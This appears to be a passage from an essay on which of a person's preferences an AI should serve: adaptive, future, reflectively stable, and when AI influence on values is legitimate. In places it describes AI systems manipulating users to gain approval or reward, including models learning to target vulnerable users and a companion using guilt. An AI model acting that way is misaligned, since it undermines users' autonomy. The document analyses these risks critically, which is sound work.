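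Our sympathy for the young Russian may also have little to do with his being the earlier self. Many of the people who will live with the result are peasants, and his plan is generous to them. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reverses a similar example. Fernanda would now like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, but she knows that in retirement she would rather donate it to charity. If she must commit today, Burri thinks it reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better. The order of the selves therefore doesn't seem to settle whose values should win.

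### Sour grapes

Experience can inform people's judgment, but it can also teach them to stop wanting what they cannot have. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983, takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences formed in this way adaptive preferences. They are a problem for utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If someone keeps the fox from the grapes, a utilitarian counts no loss, because the fox doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

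LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, the fox adapts unconsciously to escape the pain of wanting something out of reach. Elster's definition depends only on this process, not on whether the fox is objectively worse off. It also distinguishes the fox from the brother who learns to like broccoli. Both have adapted, but only the brother's judgment is informed by experience, because he has tasted broccoli and the fox has never tasted the grapes.

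The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended this worry to people in severe deprivation. Sen argued that people with little hope of a better life often learn to want only what seems feasible and to take pleasure in small mercies. Nussbaum talked with women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water. They apparently hadn't thought of themselves as malnourished until a government programme encouraged them to question their situation. An AI system that advised their local government and treated contentment as success would have had no reason to recommend improving the water supply.

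But dismissing what deprived people want is also risky. The philosopher Serene Khader warns that outsiders may mistake a different culture's idea of a good life, or a sensible response to bad conditions, for an adaptive preference. A woman who stays with a domineering husband because she would otherwise lose her home may have judged her options correctly. Khader also opposes defining adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy, because that encourages others to discount the views of the people they want to help.

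The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues that what someone has come to prefer may now be best for her, even though it would have been better for her to develop different preferences in the first place. This view supports an AI respecting the preferences of someone who has already adapted, but does not allow it to lead others into the same adaptation on the grounds that they will be content.

An assistant could test for sour grapes by making the missing option available and checking whether the person still refuses it. It could also ask for the person's reasons since, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, people construct their preferences from reasons and values. The fox's reason is that the grapes are sour, which he could check by tasting one. But an assistant that controls which options people see can also cause sour grapes. If it never shows Alice restaurants outside one company's delivery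 network, she may gradually lose interest in them.

### Lives that nobody can judge beforehand

Even if experience will improve Alice's judgment, she can't consult that later judgment when she has to choose. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some experiences transformative because they teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul argues that it is not rational to decide for or against having a child by imagining what having one would be like. As Villiger (2024) summarises the problem, people cannot anticipate the value the experience will have for them, so they cannot tell which choice is better.

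Asking people who have had the experience helps less than one might expect. In *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a single chance to become a vampire and gain immortality and great strength. All your friends and relatives have become vampires, and they say it is the best thing ever. Their reports are good evidence that vampires enjoy being vampires, but weaker evidence that a human has reason to become one. Similarly, if nearly all long-term users of an assistant are glad they adopted it, a new user will probably be glad too. But the assistant may have changed what those users value, so their approval is weaker evidence that she has reason to adopt it.

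Pettigrew treats people's ignorance of their future values as one more kind of uncertainty. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child can list the ways they might come to value being a parent and give each a probability, based partly on how other parents' values changed. Paul objects that this makes the choice inauthentic, because it defers to what other people value. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that sparse statistics about others do not give a person knowledge to act on. Pettigrew agrees that probabilities taken directly from sparse statistics are inadequate, but thinks people can use such evidence to form better ones. An AI company with records of millions of users could supply much better statistics. That would partly answer Moss's objection, but not Paul's, which applies however good the data are.

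### Glad either way

People's later judgment of a choice is also hard to use when the choice shapes the preferences they judge it by. Pettigrew's example is Deborah, who has decided to have a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. Whichever child she has, she will probably love that child too much to swap them for the one she might have had.

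Deborah will be glad of her choice whether she conceives now or waits, so her later approval cannot help her choose between them. Her present self strongly prefers to wait, and Pettigrew argues that this preference should decide her choice.

People can also regret whichever option they choose. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, could write a novel that meets her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will regret that instead. A developer who asked users afterwards whether they were glad of their choice would count both of Cheragh's options as failures and both of Deborah's as successes.

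### Manufactured approval

When an AI system's reward depends on people's later approval, it can earn that reward by changing them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this objection about recommendation systems in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A system rewarded for clicks can learn what people like, but it can also change them into people whose clicks are easier to predict. Similarly, an assistant rewarded for Alice's approval next year could gain as much from making her easier to please as from helping her live well.

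This undermines the usual reason for trusting later verdicts. Patients' opinions of a surgeon are informative partly because the surgeon has few ways to please them a year later other than operating well. If the surgeon could also change patients' standards while they were under anaesthetic, their gratitude would be weak evidence of good surgery. Waiting also helps people judge most human advisers, because first impressions wear off. But if an assistant talks to Alice every day while the developer waits for her verdict, waiting gives the assistant more time to influence her.

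In experiments by Williams and Carroll, language models trained on approval learned to target vulnerable simulated users for manipulation. Those models earned approval for the conversations themselves. If the approval came months later, it would be harder for training to connect it with whatever had produced it, so a system might not easily learn to manipulate people that slowly. But this difficulty comes from the limits of today's training methods, so it isn't a reason to trust people's later preferences as a target.

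### Weighing earlier and later selves

Pettigrew's own proposal gives no self the sole right to decide. He compares a person to a corporation made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. Each self rates an outcome by its own values, and the present self chooses by a weighted average of these ratings:

value of an outcome = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first self's rating, w₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the present self multiplies each possible outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results.

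Suppose Alice is deciding whether to emigrate. To keep the sums short, count only her present self and one later self, whose weight is w. Staying the same is worth 6 to both. Emigrating, and changing as a result, is worth 2 to her present self and 9 to her later one. Then

staying: 6(1 − w) + 6w = 6

changing: 2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w

Changing is better if 2 + 7w is more than 6, so w must be more than 4/7, or about 57%. With equal weights, changing is worth only 5.5, so she stays.

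Suppose that an AI can influence Alice after the move so that her later self rates the new life at 20 instead of 9. Moving is then worth 2 + 18w, and a weight on her later self above 2/9, or about 22%, is enough to favor it. With equal weights, moving is worth 11, so she goes, even though the new country is no better than before and her present self dislikes the idea just as much.

In general, if staying is worth n to both selves, and changing is worth m to the present self and k to the later one, changing wins when

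w > (n − m) / (k − m)

| Later self's rating of the changed life (k) | Weight the later self needs |
|---|---|
| 9 | 57% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 42 | 10% |
| 402 | 1% |

As the later Alice's rating rises, the weight it needs to outweigh her present wishes falls towards zero. Giving the later self a low fixed weight therefore doesn't prevent the AI from overriding those wishes, unless there is a limit to how highly she can rate anything. Without a limit, the weight only determines how much the AI has to change her.

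A similar problem arises without AI, and Pettigrew calls it the Stoic objection. If a person's past, present and future selves have equal weight, people should often change their values to suit their circumstances. For example, an activist with one self of each kind can make her society less oppressive, which is worth 6 to each self. Or she can do nothing and learn to approve of the oppression, which is worth 2 each to her past and present selves and k to her future self. Doing nothing has the higher total value if k is above 14. Pettigrew finds it intolerable that anyone should prefer to do nothing.

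Pettigrew's remedy is to give a self less weight the further its values are from the present self's. He allows that one might give no weight to a self that has come to value oppression. In his example, Fernando can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but will want to keep the money when he retires. The more strongly the retired Fernando wants to keep it, the further his values are from the present Fernando's, and the less his wishes count. Pettigrew says that the stronger desire and the lower weight balance out, so Fernando should commit.

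Whether they balance depends on how quickly the weight falls, which Pettigrew doesn't specify. In Alice's case, changing is the better choice if w × (k − 2) is more than 4. Suppose her later self has a weight of 0.5 when k is 9. The product is then 3.5, so she stays. If the weight is inversely proportional to the gap between her two selves' ratings (k − 2), the product stays at 3.5 however high k goes, and the AI gains nothing by raising it. But if the weight falls only with the square root of the gap, it is still about 0.31 when k is 20, which is more than the 0.22 needed, so she goes.

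An AI could also avoid the penalty by changing Alice gradually. Suppose a small change is worth 5 to her now and 7.5 once she has adapted, while staying is still worth 6. The change is then better than staying if her later self gets a weight of only a little over 40%, and it may well get more because its values are so close to her present ones. Once she has adapted, the AI can offer another small change on similar terms. After enough of these changes, she could have a life she would originally have rated at 2. Giving weight to her past selves would slow this down, but under Pettigrew's rule their weight also shrinks as her values move away from theirs.

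Burri mainly criticises the theory for giving people little practical guidance. It strictly requires only that the weights add up to one, so it can support either of Fernando's choices. People may consider distance and past sacrifices, as Pettigrew suggests, but Burri points out that they could also consider other things, such as the moral quality of a self's values. Burri doubts that any decision theory can do much better. The freedom to choose weights may suit someone making decisions about her own life, but a developer would be choosing them for other people, and a company that profits from changing its users would have a reason to favour their later selves.

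Like real-time reward, the calculation assumes that a person's different selves use the same scale. Some philosophers deny that anyone can compare ratings across selves, though Pettigrew argues that it is possible.

### No single adapted self

Pettigrew asks whether someone thinking of emigrating should follow their present values or the values they can predict having abroad. Research on migrants suggests that these predictions are difficult, because people adapt only partly, and more in some respects than in others.

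Partial adaptation can change the answer in Alice's case. Suppose she would rate life abroad at 9 only if she adapted fully, and she gets 43% of the way from 2 to 9. She would then rate her new life at about 5. (The 43% is the share of the gap in collectivism that separated the second generation in East London from the first, so it only illustrates what might happen to one person.) Both her present and later selves rate staying at 6, so staying would be the better option however much weight her later self's preferences were given.

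She would also adapt unevenly. She might come to trust her new neighbours and feel at home while keeping her religion and still ranking security above freedom. Her preferences would depend on the date too, since the Ingrian Finns' increased concern for security was already fading in their second year. A developer who wanted to serve Alice's adapted preferences would have to decide which year's preferences to use, and how to weigh the preferences that had adapted against those that hadn't.

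Pettigrew's main example depends on a similar prediction. Aneri can become a conservation officer, which all her selves value at 6, or a police officer, which her past and present selves value at 2 and her future self at 18. Her future self's rating is higher because she expects police training to make her value conformity more. She should therefore join the police if her future self's values get more than a quarter of the total weight. Pettigrew cites the study by Bardi and colleagues as evidence that training changes recruits' values like this. But that study found that recruits' values already fitted the job early on, and the clearest signs of later change were among Polish migrants. If Aneri adapts only enough to rate police work at 5, she will have given up a job that all her selves would have preferred.

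## Aligning AI to reflectively stable preferences

A developer who trusts neither Alice's current preferences nor her future ones could use privileged reward and count only the preferences she would have if she thought things through.

### What reflection leaves unchanged

Preferences are reflectively stable if a stated process of reflection returns them unchanged. Write p for a person's preferences and R for the process, which turns one set of preferences into another. Then p is stable under R if

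R(p) = p

Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of R. Suppose R consists of reading one's medical records, waiting a week and deciding again. Alice starts out wanting a burger every night. After one round she wants one every other Friday, and after another round she still does, so wanting a burger every other Friday is a fixed point.

Reflective stability takes more than approving of one's own preferences. Influenced Bob is glad to be a conspiracy theorist and natural Bob is glad not to be one, so both would pass a test of approval. Having each Bob check the theories against the evidence might distinguish them. If influenced Bob then gave up the theories, while natural Bob still had no wish to see them, only natural Bob's preferences would be a fixed point of that process. But if each Bob only thought hard about what he already believed, both might remain unchanged.

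"Stable" therefore means little until someone says what the process is. A process can also have several fixed points, or none.

### Rawls, ideal advisers and extrapolated volition

The philosopher John Rawls described one such process in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start from their considered judgments, leaving out any they made while upset or frightened, or when they stood to gain from the answer. They then look for general principles that fit these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they can revise either one, and they keep revising until the two agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. *Justice After Identity* (2026) discusses alignment in these terms and adds that the judgments and principles must also fit with background theories. It treats human preferences as evidence about how an AI should behave rather than as the final standard.

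Rawls starts from judgments that people actually make, while ideal-adviser theories appeal to what a better-informed version of a person would advise. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what he would want his actual self to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and reasoned without error. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie has an upset stomach and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

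The philosopher Michael Smith adds that the adviser's desires must form a coherent whole. The adviser must also allow for the actual person's weaknesses. After a humiliating defeat at squash, a perfectly rational player would walk over and shake hands. But if the real player is so angry that he would hit his opponent up close, his adviser would tell him to leave. Similarly, an adviser who knew that Alice could never stop at one burger might recommend none. Smith expects all fully rational people to agree about what to do in given circumstances, whereas Railton's account of a person's good does not require this agreement.

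*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) extended the idea from one person to humankind and proposed it as a goal for a future superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first condition with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. In the example for the third condition, Fred decides to kill Steve and gives a noble reason, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he would be horrified by his decision once the hatred faded, the AI should not count it as what he wants. The fourth condition is there because people form their values with other people, so the AI should not imagine each of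 them growing up alone.

The process must also be one that people would want the AI to use, so Yudkowsky intended it only as a starting point, which the AI could replace with whatever process people would prefer on reflection. A later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, makes the link with Rawls explicit by describing how to combine the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species and look for what has the most coherent support among them.

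### Advisers who have lived too many lives

In the mid-1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati asked whether anyone could have the knowledge an ideal adviser needs. To advise Alice on emigrating, the adviser would have to know what living each possible life would be like. Sobel argued that the adviser could not learn this by living the lives one after another, because each would feel different to someone who remembered the others. For example, a person who grew up Amish and knows little about other ways to live would experience Amish life differently from someone who joined after a career in New York.

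The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But each life would have taught her to value different things, and Sobel doubted that the adviser would have a single standpoint from which to compare the lives. Rosati added that what people can appreciate depends on their character. An adviser able to appreciate every life might be so unlike Alice that Alice would have no reason to take her advice.

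One reply is that most decisions don't need such an adviser. Lonnie, for example, only has to learn that he is dehydrated. Yudkowsky would call this a short distance, meaning Lonnie would readily agree if someone explained. At a long distance, people would find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and like to interfere.

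The reply works, but it means that aiming for reflectively stable preferences adds less to serving current ones. When reflection would change Alice's preferences only a little, the assistant can usually just tell her the facts and let her choose, which is compatible with serving her current preferences. The two targets differ most when reflection would change her preferences a lot, and Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strongest in those cases.

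### The same books in a different order

Even an adviser who could take in everything might reach different conclusions depending on what she took in first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterward she would say it had helped her see clearly. Requiring full information does not settle which of these judgments is right.

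A toy model shows how reading order can matter. Alice's priorities lie on a scale from 0 (only pleasure matters) to 10 (only health matters), and she starts at 5. One book argues for 8 and another for 2. After reading a book, she moves halfway towards its position, unless that position is more than 4 points from her own. She finds such positions absurd and doesn't move.

If she reads the health book first, she moves to 6.5. The pleasure book is now 4.5 points away, so she dismisses it, and rereading both only takes her closer to 8. If she reads the pleasure book first, she moves to 3.5, dismisses the health book and ends up near 2. Both 8 and 2 are fixed points, and which one she approaches depends only on the order in which she reads the books.

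Dismissing a book because it seems absurd is arguably a bias that ideal reflection would remove. Without that bias, Alice would always move halfway and never settle. As she alternated between the books, she would end up switching between 6 and 4, depending on which she read last. She could weigh both at once and stay at 5, but only by deciding that they deserve equal weight, which is partly a judgment about health and pleasure.

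Someone therefore has to choose the process, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of doing so. Facts about the world do not determine how much weight a person should give to intuitions versus simple principles. Her present views about how to reflect may conflict, and treating them as final would make them the only views she could not be mistaken about. She also cannot rely on the views she would have after reflecting, because a process that brainwashed her could leave her convinced that it was the right one, just as influenced Bob approves of his own preferences.

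Carlsmith grants that different processes of reflection might lead to roughly the same place, or that some vagueness might be tolerable. If neither is true, a person has to treat her possible idealised selves as advisers and decide for herself which to heed. If he is right, an assistant could tell Alice where several kinds of reflection would probably lead her, but it couldn't learn from any amount of data which endpoint was really hers.

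### Acting only where the endpoints agree

Even if each person's reflection has a single endpoint, different people may reach different ones. In another essay, Carlsmith asks whether people's values are similar enough to converge after reflection. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people have the detailed morality of their own culture rather than a hidden common goal for AI to discover.

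A cautious system could act only where the endpoints agree. Their agreement would still rule out many actions. Carlsmith notes that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to spend their resources on torturing cats, however much they disagreed about other things.

Yudkowsky proposes something similar but does not require unanimity. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one held by 60%. The AI should leave people's options open where their future choices are unpredictable, and stop safely if their wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably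 a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

Requiring full agreement rules out more actions as the number of endpoints grows. If each endpoint had an independent 95% chance of approving an action, 20 endpoints would all approve it 36% of the time, and 50 would all approve it 8% of the time. Real endpoints would probably agree more often, because they start from the same person or the same species. The developer must also decide which processes count. Otherwise, an endpoint that a person could reach only through brainwashing could veto almost anything, much as unlikely versions of Taylor could under ParetoUD.

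Doing nothing also has consequences. If Alice's endpoints disagree about tonight's burger, the assistant still has to either order it or not. On larger questions, requiring unanimity favours the status quo. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to reveal present-day practices that people will one day find as appalling as slavery. But if unanimity had been required in 1800, a few slaveholders whose views survived reflection could have blocked abolition.

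*Position* (2026) suggests a different safeguard, a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even idealised wishes could not override. The floor would stop an AI following Yudkowsky's proposal from deceiving people, even if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception. The paper argues that almost any set of goals needs these things to succeed. That is more convincing for accuracy, which any attempt to extrapolate people's wishes requires, than for honesty, and the paper concedes that honesty and lawfulness are not guaranteed to follow.

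### What happens when people reflect

All these proposals assume that reflection improves people's preferences. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) tested what happens when people examine their values. They suspected that many values are truisms, meaning beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have few arguments ready to support them.

In the first of three experiments, participants who analysed their reasons for holding particular values then changed how they rated those values. In the second, this happened only when the researchers had not given participants arguments for the values. Participants seem to have changed their ratings because they found few reasons for their values, not because they found good reasons against them. In the third, the effect appeared across several kinds of people. Among those who readily adapt their behaviour to the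 people around them, ratings made after analysing reasons predicted related attitudes less well than earlier ratings had.

Brief reflection can therefore move people away from their values without giving them better ones. Psychologists even use such exercises to change values on purpose. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments, mostly with university students, and concluded that researchers can change people's values. One of the techniques was asking people to analyse their reasons, as *Deflecting the Value Compass* points out.

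Longer reflection with better information can produce much larger changes, at least in opinions about policy. In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of people and invite them to read balanced briefings, talk in moderated groups and question experts. They then repeat the survey. Across eight polls for Texas electricity companies in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

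In 2019 more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend at a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country permanently fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. A control group that answered the same questions without attending changed its views much less.

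Few people change their answers this much in ordinary panel surveys, so what people say they want may be far from what they would want after a few days' thought. But many participants may have kept their values and changed their answers because they learned about costs or consequences. The results also don't show that the new opinions are stable. To show that, the organisers would have to repeat the weekend with the same people, preferably with different briefings and discussion partners, and find that their opinions no longer changed.

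### Interviews that ask for considered values

AI researchers have begun to build reflection into how they collect preferences. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans who were representative by age, sex and politics. Participants chose one of three questions that a chatbot might receive, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and discussed how the chatbot should respond. If someone began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then turned their answers into a "values card", a short list of what the person attends to when making such a choice.

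Participants then read stories in which a fictional person moved from one card's value to another's, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. It passes support along chains of arrows, so if people judge A wiser than B, and others judge C wiser than A, C also gains from the first judgment.

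In the abortion case, the value "Informed Autonomy" was the most common among participants who had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the ranking as the researchers added more people's judgments, though it fell slightly in a simple vote count. The method may therefore find relevant experience without anyone naming the experts in advance. Afterwards, 89% of participants thought their own value was in a fair position.

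Klingefjord and colleagues prefer this to Yudkowsky's approach because people can inspect the graph, whereas an AI that guesses at their idealised wishes treats them as black boxes. But the median participant finished in 15 minutes, and accepting where their value ranks does not show that they would keep it after further thought. GPT-4 also wrote the stories, following prompts designed to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Telling the same stories in reverse would help show how much of the agreement came from the writing. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) builds on this work and proposes using these richer descriptions of values in markets and democratic institutions as well as AI systems.

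*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) came closer to testing whether further reflection would change a user's preferences. In its system, a user comments on examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model guesses which features she is judging by and suggests others she might consider. If this changes her mind, she starts again, until she confirms that her view is stable. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new examples on her behalf.

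Twenty-one people used the system to define respectful behaviour for an agent picking apples in a simple grid world, and nine used it to decide what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. The system predicted their later judgments 9% to 12% more accurately than a similar one without the reflective conversation. To save time, the researchers allowed only one round of reflection. Participants also made those judgments after the conversation, so the language model may have predicted them better partly because it had helped to shape them.

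### When an AI guides the reflection

An assistant that helps Alice reflect has to decide what to raise and when to stop, and these choices can determine which views she ends up with. The designer's goal matters too. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) compares tools for AI-assisted deliberation that have different goals. Some are meant to make people's views less extreme, others to find statements that a whole group can endorse, and still others to improve an individual's moral reasoning. If Alice kept an extreme but well-founded view, that would be a failure by the first goal but might be a success by the last.

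*Deflecting the Value Compass* found that telling an AI to be neutral may not stop it from influencing people. All three models in the study moved people in the same direction, so trusting only what several AI guides agree on would not have solved the problem. A developer would do better to compare people who reflected with an AI to people who reflected without one.

Waiting would also help, because this kind of influence can fade quickly. An assistant that recorded Alice's conclusions only if she still held them a month later would avoid recording some of the influence. Waiting would help less if she talked to the assistant every day that month.

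### Would a migrant's new values survive reflection?

In the earlier example, a migrant starts taking her shoes off indoors because most households around her do. She would probably keep the habit after thinking about it. "Everyone here does it" is a good reason to follow a norm when breaking it would offend people.

Majority agreement is a weaker reason for holding a value. Suppose she has come to rank freedom above security through the same kind of conformity. Learning this might make her doubt the change. But she probably acquired her old ranking in much the same way, from the people she grew up with, so if copying the majority discredits one ranking, it discredits both. To settle on either, she needs reasons that do not depend on who is around her, and Maio and Olson's results suggest that many people have few such reasons ready.

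She has an advantage over people who never moved, because she has lived in both societies and can compare them. Sobel's objection applies to her only in part, because although she experienced the new country while remembering the old one, she will also remember the old one in the life she has to choose.

The answer also depends on whom she talks to while she reflects. If she discusses her values only with her new neighbours, she might keep the new ranking out of conformity, without examining it, and if she talks only with relatives back home, she might return to the old one for the same reason. An assistant that arranged these conversations, or stood in for the neighbours or the relatives, would help decide which ranking she ended up with.

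## When an AI's influence on values is legitimate

Alice's assistant will influence her preferences whichever of them it serves, so its developer also has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, calls this the value change problem. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* states the argument's three premises: people's values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems increasingly affect which changes happen. If these premises are true, alignment can fail either because an AI changes people's values illegitimately or because it prevents a legitimate change.

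### Ammann's premises

Ammann gives three examples of changing values. Anna stops eating meat because she has come to think animals matter morally. Bob, who already valued courage, comes to value compassion as well. Clara used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people in other ways.

The main argument that such changes are real is that people have limited minds and keep encountering things they didn't expect. If artificial wombs become possible, people will have to form a view about something they had never considered. It is hard to believe that they already held this view in a latent form, because that would mean it could have developed in only one way. A child who hates violence, for example, may grow up to be a pacifist, or to want a strong state that keeps the peace by force.

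Ammann uses "value" more broadly than Schwartz does. Anna, for example, may always have cared about suffering and only changed her mind about who suffers. In the panel surveys described earlier, adults' lasting changes were also mostly small. The premise still holds, because the argument requires only some real change, but the examples make change look more common than the surveys do.

A later essay in the series, *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, provides the criterion that the premise about legitimacy needs. It counts a change as illegitimate if something significantly impedes the person's ability to direct it and correct its course. Legitimacy therefore depends on how someone came to hold a value, not on which value it is. In one of Ammann's examples, Garry sets out to appreciate poetry before he can see much in it, with help from a friend who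 can explain what she loves about it. An AI assistant, by contrast, might narrow a user's tastes until he always asks for burger and fries, because that makes him easier to serve. The user never set out to change, and he can't correct the change if he doesn't notice it.

This criterion has gaps. Having a child changes what parents care about, and they can't correct course afterwards, yet few people would call that change illegitimate. Children don't direct their own upbringing, but some upbringings are clearly better than others. And someone could direct every step of a change that makes her cruel. The criterion therefore works best for adults and for gradual changes, which include most of what an assistant might do to Alice.

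In support of the premise about AI, the same essay argues, much as Russell did, that a company can gain by making people easier to predict. A commenter on the essay objects that a system might also gain by making someone less predictable, if her new values were easier to satisfy, and that clickbait can make users harder to predict. The commenter adds that even a benevolent company would have the problem, because nobody knows how to specify which changes to people's values are legitimate. That seems right, so better motives at AI companies would not be enough to solve it.

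An AI can also block a good change in someone's values without manipulating anyone. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how a simple measure of something people value can replace the value itself, which he calls value collapse. Suppose Alice's assistant scores her meals by calories. She starts to notice calories and stops noticing whether she cooked with friends or tried anything new, so she is less likely to discover that those things matter to her. The assistant has served the value she gave it but made it harder for her to develop a better one.

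### Should a person's deepest values ever change?

Some people accept that everyday values change but think the deepest ones never should. Someone who wants above all to protect her family has a reason not to stop caring about them, since they would then be worse protected. Ammann notes that expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, treats any change in values as undesirable or irrational. On this view, only values that serve deeper ones should change. If you want a yellow box because it contains chocolates, you should stop wanting it when the chocolates are gone, but you still value chocolate. Likewise, Garry may have valued pleasure all along and learned that poetry provides it.

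Ammann replies that one can always invent a deeper value that stayed fixed. We can explain wanting the box by wanting chocolate, wanting chocolate by wanting tasty food, and wanting tasty food by wanting pleasure. But an account that can explain any change this way can't predict which change will happen. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure, for example, doesn't tell us whether he will take up poetry or jazz. This is a good reply to the claim that deep values never change, but a weaker reply to the claim that they never should.

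There are two better answers to that claim. First, people can't reliably tell which of their values are the deepest, so an AI told to protect the deepest ones would probably lock in some that deserve revision. A man raised to fight duels, for example, might sincerely have put his honour first. Second, many people want to learn what is worth caring about, which gives them a reason, by their present values, to let their other values change. A defender could say that this wish is one of the deep values that must stay fixed. But then the defender also needs a way to tell which changes are acceptable, and no longer disagrees much with Ammann.

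### Four tests on four cases

We can test whether a change in someone's values was legitimate in four obvious ways. We can ask whether she consented beforehand, whether she approves afterwards, and whether she would have changed in the same way without AI. We can also ask whether the process was good, meaning that the AI was honest, gave her reasons she could question, and left her free to refuse. These tests often give conflicting results, as four hypothetical cases show.

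- Maya, who is 15, uses an AI tutor to pass an algebra exam. A year later she loves mathematics and wants to study it at university.
- Tom asks a therapy chatbot for help with anxiety. After some months he is calmer, and he also cares less about pleasing his family.
- Jo is lonely and talks to an AI companion every evening. When she tries to leave, it tells her how much it will miss her. She gradually stops caring about seeing friends.
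- Over ten years, most people in a country let AI assistants read their messages and listen in their homes. By the end, they find it odd that anyone used to mind.

| | Consent beforehand | Approval afterwards | Comparison with no AI | Quality of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's tutor | Only to exam help | Passes | Depends on the alternative | Passes if she can stop |
| Tom's therapy chatbot | To part of the change | Probably passes | Flags the recovery too | Passes if it is open about its methods |
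| Jo's companion | Fails | Passes | Probably fails | Fails |
| Privacy | Nobody can give it for everyone | Passes | No clear baseline | Each step may pass |

The consent test works best for Tom, who asked to change. But he only asked to be less anxious, and he could hardly have foreseen that this might change how he sees his family. Maya's new love of mathematics would fail a strict version of the test, even though it may be the best thing that happened to her that year. Individual consent isn't enough for privacy. If Tom's assistant listens while a friend visits, Tom's agreement doesn't cover the friend.

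Approval afterwards has the opposite fault, because all four changes would probably pass. Jo is content, but the companion helped to make her so. A developer could ask her again after a month without the app, when its influence might have faded. No such break is possible for the country, and many of the people judging the change there never knew anything else.

The comparison test's result depends on what one compares with. The AI changed Maya a great deal if she would otherwise have had no tutor, but hardly at all if she would have had a human teacher who inspired her just as much. Without AI, Tom might have stayed anxious, so the test would flag his recovery as well as any harm. The commenter on Ammann's essay favours the natural shifts reward described earlier, which uses the preferences the person would have had without the AI. Without the app, Jo might still care about her friends and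 object to what it did. The commenter argues that this reward at least limits how bad the effects can be, but as Derek's case showed, it does so only by the standards of the person she would have been.

The quality of the process distinguishes Maya's case from Jo's better than the other tests do. A tutor can show Maya why a proof is beautiful, and she can disagree or stop. Jo's companion uses guilt to keep her from leaving. But this test can miss influence that nobody intends, such as the shift in priorities in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. A developer who relies on a good process should also measure whether users' values are changing and, if so, find out why.

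The privacy case is the hardest for the process test, because every step might be honest and voluntary. The first person to refuse an assistant loses very little. Once employers, schools and friends all rely on assistants, someone who refuses one may lose a job. Nobody deceived or threatened her, but she is much less free to refuse than she would have been ten years earlier.

### When no untouched baseline remains

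The comparison test gets worse as AI spreads, because AI also changes people who don't use it. Let d be the effect of a person's own use on her values, and s the effect of everyone else's. Then

change in users = d + s

change in non-users = s

difference between them = d

Comparing the two groups therefore leaves out s. Suppose people in the privacy case rated privacy 8 out of 10 before assistants spread. Ten years later, users rate it 5, and the few remaining non-users rate it 6 because their friends, workplaces and news have changed. If AI caused all of this, it lowered users' ratings by three points, but the comparison shows only one.

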